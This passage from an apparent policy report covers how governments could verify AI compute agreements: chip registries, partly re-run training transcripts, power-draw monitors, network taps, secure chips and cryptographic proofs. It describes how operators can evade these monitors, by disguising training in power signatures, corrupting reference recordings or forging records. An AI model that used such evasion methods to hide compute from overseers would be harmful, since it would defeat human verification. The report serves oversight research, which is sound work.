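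A paper also doesn't show what the research cost or who paid for it. Sixty papers could come from a £27 million programme or from a much smaller one, and two funders can each claim the same paper. Readers can't tell from a paper which results it leaves out or whether any company uses the method. Outsiders can't check some published results, because only the developer has the model.

Governments can choose promises with these limits in mind. If a country promises 30 studies a year, each registered in advance and published with its code, even a rival can check from abroad whether it delivered. A promise to spend a third of a research budget on safety may be more ambitious, but confirming it requires on-site auditors and an agreed definition of safety research.

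## Checking claims about computing power and training

It is easier for an auditor to check whether a partner used the compute it promised than to judge the partner's research, because chips are physical objects that come from a few factories, draw a lot of electricity and need cooling. Governments could use the same facts to enforce a limit on training, such as a ban on unapproved runs above a certain size. Researchers have designed most of the methods below with such a limit in mind.

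*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the work a developer declares is what it claims to be, and that the developer isn't doing undeclared work in a known or hidden data centre. Many methods help with only one of these tasks. For example, a perfect record of one training run doesn't show whether the developer is running another one elsewhere.

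### Which runs are large enough to notice

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. A real training run might achieve 40% of that, or 4×10¹⁴ useful operations. For 10,000 such chips:

- Combined speed: 10,000 × 4×10¹⁴ = 4×10¹⁸ operations a second
- A run of 10²⁶ operations: 10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁸) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days
- An experiment of 10²² operations: 10²² ÷ (4×10¹⁸) = 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes

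The larger figure is the size above which an American order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report a training run.

| Operations | 100 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.9 days | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 3.1×10²³ (GPT-3, released in 2020) | 3 months | 22 hours | 2 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 8 years | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ | 79 years | 290 days | 29 days |

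An inspector who visits once a month has nine or ten chances to catch the 290-day run, but will almost certainly miss the 42-minute one. Most safety research uses runs at the small end of this range, as does much capability research. The alignment experiments that AI agents ran at Anthropic took about 30 minutes each on one graphics processor. At the speed assumed here, a run of 10²⁶ operations uses as much compute as 140 million such experiments. Compute checks can therefore support a rule about the largest training runs, but they can't show whether a country did the safety research it promised.

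The threshold for what counts as a large training run also needs to change as training becomes more efficient. Training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²² in four years. It is a bold assumption that this rate will last, but even a much slower one would force governments to keep lowering any threshold they set.

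### Counting the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the design on which much later work builds. It begins with a directory of chips:

1. Governments monitor the factories that make advanced chips and record each chip's serial number.
2. Every company that handles the chip is responsible for it until it reaches its owner, whose name goes into the directory. Owners report later sales and broken chips.
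3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm that the owner still has them and look for signs of tampering. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in the building can send the chips to a neutral site.

A directory of chips shows who has them, but not how they are used. It also reveals the size of a country's stock, which a rival's military would want to know. Tracking new chips is feasible because few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need.

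Chips already sold are much harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies or are in China, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Even 300,000 missing chips would be enough for 30 clusters of 10,000 chips, the size of the one in the example.

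Satellite images can help to find data centres, mainly because their cooling equipment is distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this works reliably above about 10 megawatts, the power used by roughly 10,000 H100s. An owner could try to hide a cluster of that size by dividing it among ten ordinary-looking buildings, although training across several sites is harder.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, including two surveys from 2025. One is by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and the other is by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both surveys cover inspectors, cameras, chip tracking and satellites. The eight proposals focus more on monitoring known data centres than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden data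 centres to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

They are more confident about known data centres, because inspectors could cut the power if all else failed. This would work technically, but their analysis deliberately leaves out law and sovereignty. It is hard to imagine the United States or China letting foreign inspectors shut down their data centres.

### Training records that an inspector partly re-runs

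Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips did. In Shavit's design, the developer has to be able to account for its work afterwards:

1. During training, the developer saves a *transcript*: the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the model at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip records a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The developer can't choose the moment, so it can't swap in a harmless model beforehand.
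3. An inspector reads the hashes on a sample of chips, and the developer has to supply a transcript that explains each one.
4. Both sides take the transcript to a *trusted cluster*, a set of computers that they have both examined and that has no outside connection. They re-run a few short segments, each from one checkpoint to the next.
5. If the re-run ends very close to the checkpoint in the transcript, the segment passes. The inspectors then run programs on the cluster to check the transcript against the rules.

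The inspector learns whether the training run complied with the rules but doesn't see the data or the model. Full re-runs would take far too much computing power. Re-running even 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips for 29 days.

Inspectors need to check only a few chips to catch a large training run. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run. If each chip records a hash about once every ten days, as Shavit suggests, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of recording at least one in a month (1 − e⁻³). A chip chosen at random from all 100,000 then has a 9.5% chance of holding evidence, so checking 24 chips gives a better than 90% chance of finding some (1 − 0.905²⁴). After a 42-minute experiment on the same 10,000 chips, only about 29 would hold a relevant hash, so inspectors would have to check about 8,000 chips for the same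 chance of success.

This calculation applies only to the part of a run beyond the legal limit, because a hash from before that point is not evidence of a violation. A government that wants to stop a run before it reaches the limit has to start asking questions earlier.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10²⁵ operations among 10 million fast chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Monitoring 20.2 million chips of the same speed would take about 470 inspectors, or 47 if they were watching for runs of 10²⁶ operations. Staffing is therefore a minor obstacle compared with getting permission to enter the buildings that house the chips.

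The main technical weakness is the training transcript. Two honest runs of the same training differ slightly because of hardware noise, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, which may let some cheating go undetected. Researchers have already published ways to forge the kind of record that Shavit's method relies on, and he acknowledged that nobody had a method that was both efficient and provably hard to forge. Committing to the training data in advance would help, but in some reinforcement learning the data don't exist until the model produces them.

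### Measuring power from outside

A developer controls its own chips and software, so a rival would rather rely on an instrument that the developer can't tamper with. Electricity use is an obvious thing to measure. During training, it follows a regular pattern as the chips repeatedly calculate, exchange results and update the model. The pattern is less regular when a model is answering users.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested whether measurements of electric current could reveal AI training on a single Nvidia H200. The researchers clamped a current probe to the power supply and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Software trained on these recordings could tell AI training from the other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in the recordings it learned from. When the researchers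 tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use, the software still detected at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises.

The drawback is that inspectors have to imagine the disguises in advance. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had described. The inspector records the permitted work, fits a statistical model to those recordings alone, and treats anything that looks different as suspicious. An alarm goes off when three of five consecutive readings don't fit the model. On one H200 GPU, the method caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden between periods of permitted work, typically within three seconds.

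It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably have to ignore alarms from single chips and look for many alarms at once, which a large training run would cause.

A dishonest operator can also corrupt the reference recordings. Kimpson added 18 five-second readings taken during training to the 340 readings used to set the alarm level. This made the monitor miss all training that shared a chip with ordinary work. The monitor still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only on that would have thought it was working. Kimpson used a very small model and didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the monitor.

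*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks at detecting training with a single power meter for the whole building, since anyone is unlikely to put a probe on every chip in a rival's data centre. A large training run repeats its cycle about once a second, but the exact speed drifts as chips heat up or slow down. The researchers therefore used a sonar technique that follows a faint tone as its pitch changes. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

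The best disguise the researchers found was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model when using the disguise. If large runs needed as much extra compute, the 290-day run would take about 560 to 1,060 days. These results are encouraging for a cheap instrument, but all the power data came from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

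### How much computing a power meter can miss

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple equation:

P = r × F + P₀

The total power a computing system draws is the number of operations per second times the energy per operation, plus the power for everything else, such as fans. The inspector sees only the total. The operator can change the energy per operation by using different number formats, data or chip settings, so the same power reading could come from many different amounts of computation.

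For example, suppose declared work takes up half of a machine's capacity and each declared operation can legitimately use between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy. An operator who uses only 0.8 can divert up to 0.4 units per declared operation to hidden work without arousing suspicion. If each hidden operation uses 0.5 units, hidden work can take up 40% of the machine's capacity (0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5).

Measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips gave similar results. In one deliberately deceptive schedule, the hidden work came to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. The theoretical worst case was 116%, which exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a faster, less precise number format. If inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose every other restriction that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

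At 41% of their peak speed, the 10,000 chips in the example could perform 10²⁶ hidden operations in about 280 days, though perhaps not all of those operations would be useful for training. At 5.9%, it would take more than five years. A power meter is therefore far more useful combined with re-runs than alone.

### Network taps

Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly. A device on the cables between them could record this traffic, and inspectors could check whether the traffic matches the work the cluster's owner declared. Baker and colleagues think such devices could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions would need new hardware beside the chips. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work.

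*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring only the link between a data centre and the outside world. A gateway would capture all traffic on that link so that inspectors could later compare it with the developer's account. This would leave fewer cables to guard, but the design exists only as a schematic. The gateway would also handle customers' private messages, so both sides would have to trust that nobody could read them.

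### Chips that report their own work

Many modern chips already have some of the features a built-in monitor would need. Before starting, such a chip checks that its basic software carries a valid signature from the manufacturer. It then records which program it runs and signs that record with a secret key stored on the chip. An inspector can check the signature remotely and learns only what the record contains, such as the program's hash.

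Building the monitor into the chip is in principle the most precise method, because the monitor sits where the computation happens, but it also requires the most trust in the manufacturer. China and the United States would each have reason to suspect a hidden switch in the other's chips. Shavit notes that hardware experts assume an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections, so inspectors would still have to check some chips for damage. Publishing the security designs would help, but owners would have to replace many older chips or put other monitors beside them.

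### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. The developer first publishes a hash of the model, then runs the computation and produces a mathematical proof that the output came from that model. Anyone can check the proof, usually with far less work than the computation took.

Zero-knowledge proofs reveal less to the inspector and depend less on trusting hardware than any other method, but the Institute for Progress considers the extra computing they require unacceptable for large models. Competitions might reduce that extra computing. The industry-funded ZPrize paid out more than $4 million for faster proofs, and average speeds improved between 2.3 and 11.3 times, depending on the category. Another limitation is that a proof covers only the computation that the developer chose to prove. According to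 Kimpson and colleagues, a "hollow" model that does little real work can pass some of these checks with little computing power.

The table compares the methods as they stood in late 2026.

| Method | What it can prove | What the inspector learns | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip directory and inspection | Who holds the listed chips | Size and place of the stock | Uses known methods, but no international system | Chips sold before tracking began |
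| Partly re-run training records | How a declared run took place | Little, if the trusted cluster is secure | Designs and small experiments | Forged records |
| Power meters | That training is taking place | Patterns of activity | Tests on single chips, simulations of buildings | Disguised work, poor estimates of quantity |
| Network taps | That traffic fits the declared work | Potentially everything sent | Mostly designs | Analysis and privacy |
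| Secure chips | Which program ran | Only the signed record | Basic features on sale | Tampering and hidden switches |
| Cryptographic proofs | That one computation was correct | Almost nothing | Works for small computations | Cost, and silence about other work |

Baker and colleagues conclude that it will probably be possible to get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies can provide evidence sooner because they need no new technology, but their usefulness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A government that had to rely on an agreement next month would depend mainly on these sources and on intrusive inspections.

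### Who pays for the research, and who wants more

The published work comes largely from universities, think tanks and non-profits. Baker and two of his four co-authors worked at RAND, an American research organisation, and Kimpson works at the University of Melbourne and at MATS, a research programme for AI safety. The Institute for Progress says that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, and calls that count optimistic. Employing 50 people at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year, less than a fifth of UK AISI's planned budget.

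On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 people had signed by early August.

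Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no company can realistically slow down alone, so each would need to know that its competitors had slowed down too. Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and the letter doesn't specify which tools to build. This vagueness probably helped attract signatures from rival companies, but it left the practical work to others.

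Fist and colleagues turned the request into a programme. They want CAISI, the American testing institute, to lead a consortium with industry that would fund research and lend out hardware. Few universities can afford this hardware, since a single rack of advanced chips can cost over $3 million and a good test cluster tens of millions. The consortium would also build a data centre where outsiders can verify the work. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would run their own research programmes, and intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips abroad.

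Fist and colleagues' most useful proposal is a contest in which each team would receive a small cluster and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught or by proving that another team had broken one. The contest would add an opponent who studies the detector, which Kimpson's experiments lacked. They admit that no contest would match a determined intelligence service.

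They also argue that verification would make a slowdown less drastic. Without it, governments might have to shut whole data centres to be sure that nobody was doing the most dangerous work. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect prefers to slow down first and use the time to build verification. But rivals are least likely to accept a slowdown that nobody can check. Governments would do better to start the research now, whether or not they agree on a slowdown. The UN institution that the Call for Control proposes would also need verification tools.

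An American consortium may struggle to persuade China to trust its instruments. Fist and colleagues recognise this but prioritise speed. They suggest that the US-China dialogue discuss which technologies each side would accept, and that the Network collaborate with the Chinese institute on verification.

### The experiment of 1988

Rivals have tested verification tools together before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they didn't ratify it for years, largely because the US government doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September.

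The Americans favoured a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed indicated the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred measuring seismic waves. Testing both methods on the same explosions let each government see how accurate they were and how much secret information they exposed. The two countries signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

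In a modest AI version, each country could set up 100 older chips that hold no secrets, let the other side attach its own power meter, and run a mix of declared and hidden work. They would then compare the alarms with what the chips had actually done. Both sides would learn how well the meter works without exposing a frontier model.

The comparison with nuclear tests is weaker in other ways. The scientists of 1988 had to measure one number, for an event that shook the ground thousands of kilometres away, under a limit that both governments had already accepted. The United States and China have no agreed limit on training, and a hidden training run produces no comparable signal. Governments also owned the nuclear test sites, whereas private companies own most of the American data centres and would want to protect their customers and trade secrets. A training limit also loses its meaning as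 methods improve, which was not true of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. A joint AI experiment would therefore have to be repeated every year or two with new chips and new ways of hiding training runs.
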